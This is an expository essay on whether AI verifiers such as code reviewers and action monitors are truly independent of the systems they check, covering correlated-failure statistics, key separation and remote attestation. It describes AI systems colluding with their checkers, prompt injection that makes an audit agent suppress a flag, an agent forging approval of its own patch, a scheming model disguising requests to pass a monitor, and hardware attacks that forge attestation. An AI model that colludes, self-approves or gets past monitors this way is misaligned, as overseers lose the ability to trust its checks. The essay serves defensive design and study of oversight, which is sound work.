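# Checkable proxies for independence between AI systems and their verifiers

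## What it means for a verifier to be independent

AI systems increasingly check the work of other AI systems. For example, one language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it) may write code that another reviews, or answer exam questions that another grades. A model may also decide whether to let an agent, which is a model that can run commands and edit files, delete something. These checks are fast and inexpensive, but they are of little use if the checker makes mistakes on the same cases as the system it checks, or if the two work together. Engineers and auditors therefore want the checker to be independent. They cannot observe independence directly, so they test conditions they can observe, such as whether the two systems sign their work with different cryptographic keys or descend from different models.

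Code review is an everyday example. A coding agent writes a patch, a proposed change to a program, and submits it as a pull request, a request to merge the patch into the shared code. A second model then reads the patch and approves it. In a 27 August update, GitHub (2026), a site where developers store and merge code, extended full reviews by its Copilot tool to pull requests opened by Copilot's own coding agent. Five days later, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) introduced an option for administrators to count Copilot's approval toward the number a project requires before merging. The option is off by default and still in public preview.

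Here, the checked system is the coding agent, and the verifier is the model that reviews its patches. When the verifier approves a patch, how much more confident should we be that the patch works?

How much a verifier's approval tells us depends on two rates: how often it accepts patches that work, and how often it accepts patches that don't. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured both for three of Anthropic's Claude models, on 90 patches to the web framework Django. The wrong patches had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests but failed a stricter test. In the best setting, the reviewer accepted 33 of the 35 correct patches and 25 of the 55 wrong ones. It was about twice as likely to accept a correct patch as a wrong one, so its approval roughly doubles the odds that a patch is right. If one in six incoming patches is wrong, the share of correct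 patches rises from 83.3% before review to 91.2% among those approved. These results may understate the reviewer's accuracy, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the stricter test may demand more than the original task did.

Independence alone does not make a verifier useful. A coin toss is completely independent of the coding agent, but its approval is useless as evidence because it is equally likely to accept good and bad patches. A verifier also needs the ability to spot errors and access to the material that would reveal them. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), a small reviewer model that saw only the patch accepted all nine patches in a design set that left out required behaviour.

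Independence matters because a verifier's general skill may not carry over to the particular system it checks. Shen and colleagues drew their patches from many coding agents, so 25 in 55 is an average across those agents. A project that uses one coding agent needs to know how often the verifier accepts that agent's mistakes, and that rate could be much worse than the average.

### Three ways an approval can be worthless

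An approval can fail to carry information for three quite different reasons, and a remedy for one of them does little about the others.

Independence fails trivially when the checked system and the verifier are secretly the same party. An agent might open a pull request from one account and approve it from another, or a company might hire an auditor that it owns. In either case, no second party has checked the work. The remedy is to require proof that there are two parties, which software can enforce. Under the rule in GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a developer asks Copilot for a pull request and then approves it, that approval doesn't count toward the required number, and another reviewer has to approve it. The rule depends on who the approver is and doesn't test whether the other reviewer would notice a bug.

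Two parties can also be separate and make the same mistakes. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes how this can happen unintentionally. An agent misreads a specification, then writes a program and tests that both fit the misreading, so the program passes. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent does not pick up the misreading from the program or its author's notes, and two copies of one model may be prone to the same misreading anyway. A joint failure occurs when the checked system errs and the verifier accepts the error. The pair shows correlated failure when joint failures happen more often than the two separate error rates would predict and nobody has arranged them. Giving the parties new keys does not prevent correlated failure. To reduce it, the two parties need to differ in whatever produces the mistakes, which may be the model, its training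 data, the information it has, or the method of checking.

Finally, the verifier may be able to catch the error but let it through because the two systems coordinate. This is collusion, and it can happen with or without messages between them. A different background and excellent error detection don't help if the verifier colludes, so designers have to remove the channel, incentive or opportunity for collusion. Collusion is also the hardest of these problems to test for, because two systems that coordinate only when the stakes are real will look independent in every trial.

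An example in Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, shows how little the remedies overlap. An agent matches a company's invoices to its orders and flags anything odd. A supplier hides an instruction in a note to make the agent suppress a flag (prompt injection). If internal audit uses a second agent built on the same model family, the instruction will tend to fool that agent too. A model from another vendor is more likely to catch it. A rule-based matching program is enough to catch a duplicate invoice. Neither helps if an employee rewrites the log afterwards; detecting that requires a log that shows tampering. For covert coordination between the two agents, Ghanem and Al-Bander's remedy is to remove any vendor or tools the agents share. The analysis includes no measurements of deployed agents, and it assumes that the people in charge do not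 collude outside the channels the scheme covers. On the paper's grading scale, the internal audit, with a real audit team and a second agent, gets the same bottom grade as a company that lets the agent report on itself.

### Independence belongs to a pair of systems

In ordinary speech a person or a firm is independent, full stop. Statistically the word describes two systems together, on a particular set of tasks. Suppose a coding agent gets 10% of its tasks wrong, and a verifier misses 20% of errors in general, measured on errors that have nothing to do with that agent. If the two are independent, the verifier will also miss 20% of the agent's errors, and 2% of all tasks will end in an accepted mistake. If the verifier happens to be blind to exactly the errors that the agent makes, the figure is 10%, the same as with no verifier at all. The verifier's 20% miss rate on other people's errors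 remains true throughout, and is no help. (The formulas come in the next section.)

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, concludes that nobody can certify a verifier as independent in isolation, because the same verifier may be independent of one coding agent and correlated with another. It may also be independent of an agent on one class of error, such as mishandled memory, but correlated with it on another, such as file permissions. Ghanem would measure human reviewers by the same method as models, since someone who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view has partly adopted the machine's mistakes. A measurement also goes out of date when either system changes, so he wants a new one after every update.

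A single decision doesn't show whether a verifier is independent. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) describes how Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service, lost $1.78 million after Claude Opus 4.6 helped write faulty code for a price feed. According to Web3 Is Going Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, the feed valued a token at just over a dollar when its market price was around $2,200. Rekt's *Moonwell* reports that Copilot had looked at all four changed files and left four comments, and that people had also reviewed the change.

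The incident can't show that the two AI systems share a blind spot. Independent pairs sometimes fail together by chance, and some errors get past almost everyone. The security auditor who first blamed Claude later granted that even senior developers could have made the same mistake. Distinguishing chance from a shared blind spot requires counting joint failures over many tasks. If the pair above is independent, it should fail together on 2% of tasks. Suppose another pair fails together twice as often. Over 100 tasks, the expected counts are two and four, but an independent pair will produce four or more joint failures about one time in seven, so a count of four is weak evidence against independence. Over 1,000 tasks, the expected counts are 20 and 40, which are easy to tell apart.

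It is hard to collect a thousand tasks with reliably correct answers. Shen and colleagues changed 11 of their 90 labels after rechecking them, and more than half of the patches they call wrong remain open to argument. An auditor may also lack access to one of the two systems, and a project that must decide now whether to merge a patch can't wait for a statistical study of its reviewer. In practice, people therefore use independence proxies, which are testable conditions that stand in for independent failure.

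### The four proxies, and some vocabulary

Two common proxies concern the parties. A test of keys shows that two approvals were signed with different cryptographic keys, which are secret numbers that only their holders can use to sign. A test of operators shows that different organisations run the two systems, where an operator is whoever can change, stop or instruct a system.

The other two proxies, lineage and training data, concern the models. A model's *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. A *base model* is the result of the long first stage of training on general text. *Fine-tuning* alters existing weights through further, usually much shorter, training on narrower material. Many products with different names are fine-tuned versions of one base model. A model's lineage is the chain of weights it descends from.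 *Distillation* trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, so the student can take on the teacher's habits without inheriting any weights. A lineage test checks whether the two models' weights have a common ancestor, and a training-data test checks for overlap in what the models learned from.

Vendors sometimes disclose none of this. Ghanem and Al-Bander have a sensible rule: "unknown is not independent". If a vendor withholds the lineage, an auditor who follows this rule can award at most grade 1, on a scale from 0 to 3, for separateness of components.

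Most verifiers that are themselves models take one of two forms. A *model as judge* grades finished work, as the code reviewers above do. A *monitor* watches an agent while it works and can block an action. Both are in everyday use. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now uses a classifier by default to evaluate each action, where the user once had to approve every command. OpenAI's equivalent sends an agent's riskier requests to a second agent, which approves about 99% of them, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

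That 99% approval rate means little by itself. Nearly all the requests may be harmless, in which case a monitor that approves everything would have almost the same rate as a good one. Trębacz and colleagues got a more useful figure from test cases they built to be dangerous. The monitor refused 90.3% of those in which an agent oversteps while trying to finish a task, for example by weakening security settings. They also warn against relying on the monitor to stop a scheming model, because such a model could word its request to look harmless.

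The four proxies leave out a good deal of what two systems can have in common. Ghanem lists six things that two roles, such as the one that writes code and the one that checks it, can share:

- Data: the text and code that the models learned from.
- Lineage: the same base weights, a common teacher in distillation, or the same family of designs.
- Training procedure and vendor: the same methods and safety data for shaping behaviour, and the same tests for judging the result.
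- Tools and context: the same surrounding software, instructions and sources of information.
- Method of checking: whether a check relies on a trained model, on a fixed program that applies set rules, or on a mathematical proof.
- What the check is against: the model's own expectation, a written specification, or the need that the system exists to meet.

Using a different vendor addresses the third item and part of the second. It usually does not address the first, because vendors train on much the same public material. None of the four proxies (keys, operators, lineage and training data) covers the last three items, so a system and its verifier could pass every test and still work from the same faulty specification.

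### Three questions for every proxy

Passing a test of independence usually proves something narrower than the test's name suggests. For example, two valid signatures from two keys prove that both keys were used, but not that two people were involved or that anyone looked at the work.

A second question is how easily someone could pass the test without being independent. A test that requires separate accounts, for example, is easy to pass because opening another account costs almost nothing. Some failures of this kind involve no cheating. Ghanem points out that two organisations can fully comply with IEEE 1012, the long-standing engineering standard for independent verification, by keeping their staff, management and money separate, yet have the same blind spots because they license the same model.

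Finally, only measurement can show how much joint failure the condition removes, because two systems can differ in real and expensive ways that don't make them less likely to fail together. Sion and April tried two kinds of separation on three small software services. Their coding agent made no mistakes on these, so they measured how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests would catch, which measures the verifiers' ability to find faults more than it measures joint failure. The agent's own tests caught 85.1%. A second copy of the same model, which had not seen the agent's conversation, wrote tests that caught 95.4%. A model from another provider, working under the same conditions as the second copy, caught 85.1%. That model may have been a weaker tester, since the study compared only one pair of models. But a customer who had switched providers here to get a more independent check would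 have caught fewer faults than one who used a second copy of the same model.

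## How to calculate the chance that system and verifier fail together

The 2% joint failure rate in the previous section came from multiplying the agent's error rate by the verifier's miss rate. For most real pairs that product is too low, because tasks that are hard for the agent tend to be hard for the verifier too.

### What the averages leave out

For a single item x, such as a bug to fix or a question to answer, let b(x) be the probability that the checked system gets it wrong, and t(x) the probability that the verifier then misses the error. The chance that both fail on that item is b(x) times t(x). The joint failure rate over all the work is the average of this product, written E[b(x)t(x)].

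Multiplying the two overall rates gives E[b(x)]E[t(x)], the product of the averages, which is usually a different number. The gap between the two is, by definition, the covariance of b and t:

E[b(x)t(x)] = E[b(x)] · E[t(x)] + Cov(b(x), t(x))

The covariance is positive if the verifier tends to miss errors more often on items where the system errs more often, negative if it tends to miss them less often on those items, and zero if there is no tendency either way.

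Suppose 90% of items are easy and 10% are hard:

| | Share of items | System errs (b) | Verifier misses (t) | Joint failures per 1,000 items overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 90% | 1% | 5% | 0.45 |
| Hard items | 10% | 31% | 55% | 17.05 |
| All items | 100% | 4% | 10% | 17.5 |

The actual rate is 17.5 accepted errors per 1,000 items, and nearly all of them come from the hard tenth of the work. Multiplying the averages, 4% and 10%, gives only 4 per 1,000. The covariance accounts for the other 13.5.

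Dividing the true rate by the rate under independence gives the coincident-failure ratio, R, which is about 4.4 here. Ghanem writes it as rho, but most other papers use that letter for correlation, so R is less likely to confuse readers. R is also the share of the system's errors that the verifier misses, divided by the share of errors it misses in general. Here the system makes 40 errors per 1,000 items and the verifier misses 17.5 of them, or 44%, compared with 10% of errors in general, and 44% divided by 10% is 4.4.

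The verifier's general miss rate depends on which items contain the planted errors. Ghanem measures this rate on errors planted without reference to the checked system. If an auditor planted half of them in hard items, the verifier would miss 30%, and R for the same pair would be about 1.5. The planted errors need to be spread across easy and hard items in the same proportions as the real work.

A low R also doesn't guarantee safety, because R measures only how far off the estimate is when the two failure rates are multiplied. The harm is measured by the joint failure rate. If hard items made up half of the work instead of a tenth, R would fall to 1.8, but accepted errors would rise to 85.5 per 1,000.

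### Why separate development is not enough

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. To make critical programs safer, they had separate teams write the same program, ran all the versions and took a majority vote. They hoped that teams who never spoke to each other would make unrelated mistakes. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that teams working in isolation can still make related mistakes.

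They imagined a large population of programmers and asked what proportion would write a program that fails on a given input. Programs by two randomly chosen programmers have the same probability of failing on that input, so b and t are the same function. The covariance is then that function's variance, which can't be negative because it is the average squared distance from the mean. It is zero only if every input is equally likely to cause a failure. Otherwise, separately written programs fail together more often than independence predicts.

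Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the condition is chosen at random, each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails in 25% of tosses. Both actually land tails in 26% of tosses, although neither coin affects the other.

The effect can be much larger when failures are rare. In a toy example from *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), one input accounts for 99% of use and no program ever fails on it. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. But once one program has failed, a second fails on the same input 64% of the time, because the first failure is strong evidence that the input is hard. Dividing 64% by 0.58% gives an R of about 110.

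This means that more versions are needed to reach a given reliability. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case in which a single program fails twice in 10,000 runs and the designers want a majority vote that fails less than once in a billion. Five versions would be enough if failures were independent, but under their model it takes seventeen. Eckhardt and Lee invented the spread of difficulty for this calculation because nobody had measured it.

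In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a missile-launch program on a million inputs, and found that the versions failed together clearly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Redundancy still helped a good deal, though. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a majority vote of three programs failed on 131.

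A checked system and its verifier do different jobs, so b and t are no longer the same function. Ghanem points out that the covariance still can't be negative if both probabilities rise with the same underlying difficulty. He also expects joint failure to be more likely when the system and verifier share a model, because the mistakes a model tends to write look normal to it, so it tends not to flag them.

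There is some evidence that language models fail together for reasons beyond the difficulty people would recognise. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether the first implies or contradicts the second. The majority was right 72% of the time, 22 percentage points less than Kohli calculates for independent judges. He measured difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about each item, and this explained only 6.8% of the shortfall. At least two thirds remained unexplained across all his datasets, even when he sorted items more finely by difficulty. The rest could still come from difficulty that human disagreement doesn't capture, because the items that divide people may not be the ones that are hard for models.

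### Methods that fail on different items

Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that everyone draws on the same pool of methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If two teams use deliberately different methods, what is hard for one may be easy for the other. The covariance can then be negative, in which case their programs fail together less often than independent programs would.

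For example, if the checked system from the table had a verifier that missed 11% of errors on easy items and 1% on hard ones, the verifier's average miss rate would still be 10%. But joint failures would fall from 17.5 per 1,000 to 1.3, and R would be about 0.3.

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) gives a real example of such a pair. It uses data from an experiment in which students looked for eight planted faults in each of two railway-signalling programs. Some students read the code and others tested the running program. In the second program, 81% of readers but only 28% of testers missed one fault, while 94% of testers but only 15% of readers missed another. On average, readers missed 44% of the faults and testers 49%, so independence predicts that a reader and a tester together would miss 21.7%. The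 actual figure was 17.9%. Two readers would have missed 25.3%, more than independence predicts for them.

In the first program, though, the covariance between reading and testing was slightly positive, and eight faults per program is very little data. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They think different methods are worth having even when the covariance is positive, because two equally good methods should fail together less often than one of them used twice. If the second method is much weaker, the pair can do worse than the first method used twice, even when the two methods are very different.

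### Working from two records of right and wrong

Nobody can observe b(x) and t(x) directly, but an auditor can record whether the system got each item wrong and whether the verifier accepted a wrong answer to it. The correlation between these two records is phi, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models that judge the same false claims. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the claims, they both accept

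p₁p₂ + phi · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the rate under independence. The second term is the covariance, because phi is a correlation, which is the covariance divided by the product of the two records' standard deviations. The formula also applies to a system and its verifier, with p₁ as the system's error rate and p₂ as the verifier's miss rate. In the worked example, p₁ is 4%, p₂ is 10% and phi is 0.23.

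A correlation of 0.23 sounds mild, yet this pair fails together more than four times as often as independence predicts. The reason is that the same phi matters more when errors are rare. Dividing the formula by p₁p₂ gives

R = 1 + phi · √((1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (p₁p₂))

With phi at 0.23, R is 1.3 for two systems that each fail 40% of the time and about 24 for two that each fail 1% of the time. Real models show the same effect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three leading models from different companies, each of which was wrong about 8% of the time when judging pairs of answers. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Their phi was 0.56, for which the formula gives an R of about 7.4.

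The two error rates also limit how often both systems can fail together, whatever the correlation. The joint rate can't exceed the error rate of the better system, so it is at most the smaller of p₁ and p₂. It is at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative. For rates of 4% and 10%, joint failures must lie between 0 and 40 per 1,000, so R can't exceed 10 and phi can't exceed 0.61. A phi of 0.23 is therefore more than a third of the worst possible value. Gorbett and colleagues suggest reporting phi as a share of its maximum for this reason.

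They also warn that a less correlated verifier may not be better. Suppose a project replaces the verifier in the example with an independent one that misses half of all errors. Phi falls from 0.23 to zero, but accepted errors rise from 17.5 to 20 per 1,000. An independent verifier would reduce accepted errors only if it missed fewer than about 44% of errors.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Some projects use a panel of models and take a majority vote. The usual measure of what the panel's size is worth is the effective number of votes, which for k judges is

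k / (1 + (k − 1) · mean phi)

where mean phi is the average correlation over all pairs of judges. The formula comes from survey statistics. Averaging k independent judgements divides the random variation by k, but if the judgements are correlated the variation falls by less. The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges that would reduce it by the same amount.

Kohli's nine judges had a mean phi of 0.39, so they were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 effective votes. Five of them supplied almost two. Adding more judges of the same kind would barely help, because the formula approaches 1 divided by mean phi, or about 2.6 for this panel, as the number of judges grows.

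This number doesn't measure how accurate the judges are. Hossain and colleagues compared panels on the same 400 pairs of answers. Ten judges built from small open models were worth 3.75 votes, and their majority was right 60% of the time, counting ties as wrong. The three leading models were worth only 1.4 votes, but their majority was right 93% of the time.

You also can't calculate how often the whole panel fails at once from the effective number of votes. Phi and the two error rates determine this for two systems, but Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise phi and the error rates don't determine it for three or more. For example, three judges could each be wrong half the time, with a phi of zero for every pair. If they are fully independent, all three fail together on one item in eight. With the same error rates and phi, it could instead be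 that either none or exactly two of them fail on every item, so all three never fail together. It could also be that either exactly one or all three fail on every item, in which case all three fail together on one item in four.

Chen assumes that all models fail on the same share s of items, and that on the rest each model fails independently with probability a. All m models then fail together at a rate of s + (1 − s)aᵐ. Adding models shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change s. When Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, all of them failed on 5.2%, about two and a half times what a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. That is only 17 problems, so the size of the excess is uncertain.

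### What happens when verifiers are stacked

A project can also run verifiers in sequence and release an answer only if all of them accept it. If the verifiers were independent, each would remove the same share of the remaining errors, and a handful would remove nearly all of them. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) works out what happens if some errors are more likely than others to get past a verifier.

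The later verifiers in the row see only the errors that fooled the earlier ones, and these are the hardest to catch. Suppose 10% of the system's errors pass every verifier, and each verifier misses 30% of the rest. A single verifier then lets through 10% plus 30% of the other 90%, or 37% in all. Someone who measured that 37% and assumed independence would multiply it by itself for each further verifier:

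| Verifiers in a row | Errors let through | Prediction under independence | Share of remaining errors that the last verifier catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.0% | 37.0% | 63% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 13.7% | 51% |
| 3 | 12.4% | 5.1% | 31% |
| 4 | 10.7% | 1.9% | 14% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 0.7% | 5% |

Five verifiers let through about 10.2% of errors, nearly 15 times the predicted rate. The fifth costs as much to run as the first but catches almost no errors that the first four miss. Adding more verifiers never brings the rate below 10%. If half of the system's answers are wrong and the verifiers never reject a correct one, at most 91% of the released answers can be correct.

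Without the blind spot there is no ceiling, but accuracy can still rise slowly as verifiers are added. Han considers verifiers that miss 30% of errors on average, where some errors are much harder to catch than others but none is impossible. Half of the answers again start out wrong. If the verifiers failed independently, 99.8% of released answers would be correct after five verifiers, but the true figure is 95.3%. After ten, it is 98.2%, whereas with independent failures fewer than one released answer in 100,000 would be wrong.

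Real verifiers also reject some correct answers, so adding more verifiers in a row can lower the share of released answers that are correct. In another of Han's examples, each verifier accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. The released answers are 69% correct after one verifier and 79% after five, but only 62% after twenty. By then, most correct answers have been rejected by at least one verifier, and the wrong answers that remain are the ones that verifiers almost always accept.

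Han tested the theory only on simulated data, so these figures show what correlation can do, not how large its effect is for any real verifier. A blind spot is also hard to measure. Only errors that always pass create a ceiling, and in his simulations, five verdicts on each error were too few to distinguish them from errors that pass 97% of the time, though fifty were enough.

The theory also treats the verifiers as interchangeable, which suits repeated runs of one model better than a mixture of different checks. Han advises changing the model family, the type of check or the evidence it uses instead of adding more similar verifiers. In the example above, a sixth verifier of the same kind would reduce the errors let through from 10.2% to 10.1%, while a different kind of check that caught half of the remaining errors would reduce them to 5.1%.

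## Separate keys and hardware attestation

The simplest independence proxy is a rule that the checked system and its verifier must sign with different cryptographic keys. In an ordinary digital signature scheme, each signer has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may have. To sign a verdict, the signer's software computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the verdict changes, and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the exact bytes of the verdict, and nobody can feasibly produce the signature without the private key.

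A valid signature proves only that a person or program with access to the private key signed the message. A three-line script can sign "approved" for every patch it receives, and its signatures will be as valid as those of a careful reviewer. If the signed message contains only the word "approved", anyone can copy the signed message from a harmless patch and attach it to a harmful one. A useful signed verdict includes the hash of the patch and a number that the project issued for that one review.

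### One party can hold many keys

Making a new pair of keys takes a fraction of a second and costs almost nothing, so a project that requires signatures from two keys may get both from one party. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), the standard analysis of this problem, studied networks where computers can identify each other only through messages. Douceur pointed out that the hash of a public key is useful as an identity because nobody can forge it and it stays the same across messages, but it doesn't show that two identities belong to two parties.

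Douceur argues that without a trusted authority to certify identities, two parties can directly prove that they are distinct only by doing something one party couldn't do alone. For example, a tester could send every identity a hard computing puzzle at the same moment. But someone with 50 times the computing power of the weakest acceptable participant could then pass as 50 participants. If the tester sends the puzzles at different times, one machine can solve them in turn and pass as any number of participants. Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers doesn't help, because if q members must vouch for each newcomer, q dishonest members can admit as many false identities as they like.

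False identities weaken any system that relies on a majority. If the system can tolerate a fraction φ of its identities being faulty, and each faulty party can present g identities, it can tolerate only a fraction φ/g of its parties being faulty. For example, a panel that can withstand a third of its votes being dishonest can withstand only a fifteenth of its members being dishonest if each dishonest member casts five votes.

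Many approval systems require m valid signatures from n registered keys. If a project registers five keys and requires three signatures, a thief with two keys can't approve anything, and the project can keep operating after losing two keys. In general, the rule protects against the theft of up to m − 1 keys and the loss of up to n − m. It doesn't ensure that more than one party agrees, because one party may legitimately hold m keys. The number of parties who must agree is the smallest number who together hold m keys.

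Even the protection against theft depends on where the keys are stored. If thieves have a 1% chance of stealing each key in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that they get three or more of the five is about one in 100,000. If all five keys are on one server, thieves who break into it get them all, and the chance is 1%.

### What separate keys do prevent

Suppose someone plants an instruction in a file that a coding agent reads, and the agent then tries to approve its own patch. If the program that merges patches only checks a log for the word "approved", an agent that can write to the log can forge the approval. Requiring a signature from the reviewer's key prevents this as long as the agent can't reach the key. But an agent that runs under the same account on the same machine as the reviewer can probably read the reviewer's key and sign in its name, in which case giving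 them separate keys doesn't prevent the forgery.

Signatures also expose later edits. In the invoice example from Ghanem and Al-Bander, an employee rewrites the log after the audit. If the verifier has signed each entry, an edited entry no longer matches its signature. Deleting an entry leaves no broken signature, so each entry should also contain the hash of the one before it. The employee could still cut off the end of the log without detection, unless someone outside the company has kept a copy of the latest hash.

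These are real failures, and keys are an easy way to stop them. But an agent that can't forge the reviewer's signature can still fool the reviewer into signing, and the reviewer's operator can sign anything.

### How remote attestation works

An operator who promises a careful reviewer model could run a cheaper one, or a three-line script, and sign the results with the right key. Remote attestation is a way to prove to someone elsewhere which software a machine has loaded. It relies on processors with a trusted execution environment, which encrypts and isolates a program's memory so that even the machine's operating system can't read or change it. Running programs this way is called confidential computing.

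*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, names the roles in attestation. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. An endorser, usually the chip's manufacturer, vouches for the machine's ability to produce honest evidence. A reference value provider supplies the measurements that good software should have. The relying party is whoever acts on the result. The RFC calls the party that examines the evidence the "verifier", but "appraiser" avoids confusion with the model that reviews the patch.

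*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a current arrangement for language models. The model runs in a protected virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system, on an Intel processor. The protection extends to NVIDIA's AI chips and to the links between them. If a project used this arrangement for a code reviewer, attestation would go roughly as follows:

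1. The appraiser sends the machine an unpredictable number, or nonce, so that the operator can't reuse an old report.
2. Trusted firmware on the processor hashes the software that the virtual machine is about to load. This hash is the measurement. Each layer of software can then measure the next before starting it. A model's weights usually load later, so the measured software has to hash the model file and add that hash to the evidence.
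3. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and the nonce, with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The AI chip produces a second report on its own state.
4. The appraiser checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates, checks the nonce, and compares the measurements with the expected values.
5. The relying party, here the program that merges patches, decides whether to accept verdicts from this machine. In the Blackwell arrangement, the AI chip also withholds the keys for its encrypted session until the evidence passes.

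*C8s* (2026), a design for running many protected machines as one cluster, simplifies the comparison by combining the evidence from the processor and the AI chip in a single report.

The measured program must not be able to alter the part of the machine that measures it, or it could forge its own evidence. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require the two to be isolated from each other. The same condition applied to the reviewer's key, but here hardware enforces it.

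To connect the report to a verdict, the reviewer program creates a new signing key inside the protected memory and includes the public half in the report. The private half never leaves that memory, so any verdict with a valid signature from that key came from this code, running this model file. Unlike with an ordinary signature, an operator can't swap in a cheaper model without changing the measurement.

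### What an attested verdict leaves open

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version of the technology, describes the main limitation: "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." A reviewer that misses half of all bugs will still miss half of them when it runs inside a trusted execution environment.

Attestation also provides very little evidence about whether the reviewer is related to the coding agent. If their model files have the same hash, they are the same model. But different hashes are almost no evidence that the models are unrelated, because changing one of a model's billions of weights gives the file a completely new hash and leaves the model's behaviour practically the same. A rule that requires different model hashes is therefore about as easy to satisfy as one that requires different keys.

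Someone also has to decide which measurements to expect. *RFC 9334* allows one organisation to hold several roles, so an operator might both supply the expected values and appraise the evidence. The result then shows only that the operator's machine runs what the operator intended.

The operator may also control the reviewer's input and how many times it runs. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second run can give a different verdict. Suppose a reviewer wrongly accepts a particular bad patch one time in ten. An operator who runs the reviewer 20 times on that patch has an 88% chance of getting at least one approval, and can submit that approval with a valid attestation. The project can prevent this by supplying the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices, provided that the rest of the computation is exactly repeatable.

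Finally, a genuine attestation report doesn't necessarily come from the machine at the other end of the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker can divert the connection so that the user checks a legitimate server but encrypts data for a compromised one. None of the seven ways the researchers tried of tying the evidence to the connection prevented this attack. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp.

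### Relying on the chip maker

Relying on an attestation means trusting the chip's manufacturer. With AMD's chips, for example, the customer has to trust that AMD built no backdoor into the silicon, keeps its root keys secret, has no exploitable flaws in its security firmware and distributes authentic certificates. The customer also has to trust whoever houses the machine not to tamper with it physically. *AMD SEV-SNP* points out that this is usually the same cloud company whose software the customer is trying not to trust.

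These assumptions can fail without anyone touching the hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrated a software-only attack on the first generation of AMD processors with this protection. The attack extracts the secret seed used to derive a processor's attestation keys. Someone with that seed can sign reports that falsely list the firmware as up to date.

If all of a project's verifiers run on one maker's chips, a design flaw undermines the evidence for all of them. Buying more machines of the same kind doesn't help, just as adding models doesn't reduce the share of items on which all of Chen's models fail together. A second manufacturer helps only if the evidence from either one is enough to expose a false result. Pairing an Intel processor with an NVIDIA chip doesn't meet that condition, because each part's protection depends on the other.

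Since 2025, researchers have demonstrated several physical attacks on these processors. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Disclosed | Cost of parts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Under €50 | Extracted protected data from servers with older DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Extracted attestation keys from servers with current DDR5 memory |
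| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 | Forged attestation on an Intel server with DDR5 memory |

According to KU Leuven, the Battering RAM attack requires only limited physical access to a server's motherboard. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that the keys TEE.fail extracts also undermine attestation for NVIDIA's AI chips, because that attestation relies on the processor beside those chips. An attacker can then run an AI workload without any protection while the attestation evidence shows that it is protected.

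De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, forged the evidence in a different way. On an Intel server, they started their own virtual machine, which could have contained any backdoor, and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate program. The processor then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. This works even in the stricter of Intel's two protection modes. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that, to cover the large memory of a cloud server, the designs leave out a check that data is current, so the processor accepts old encrypted data as new.

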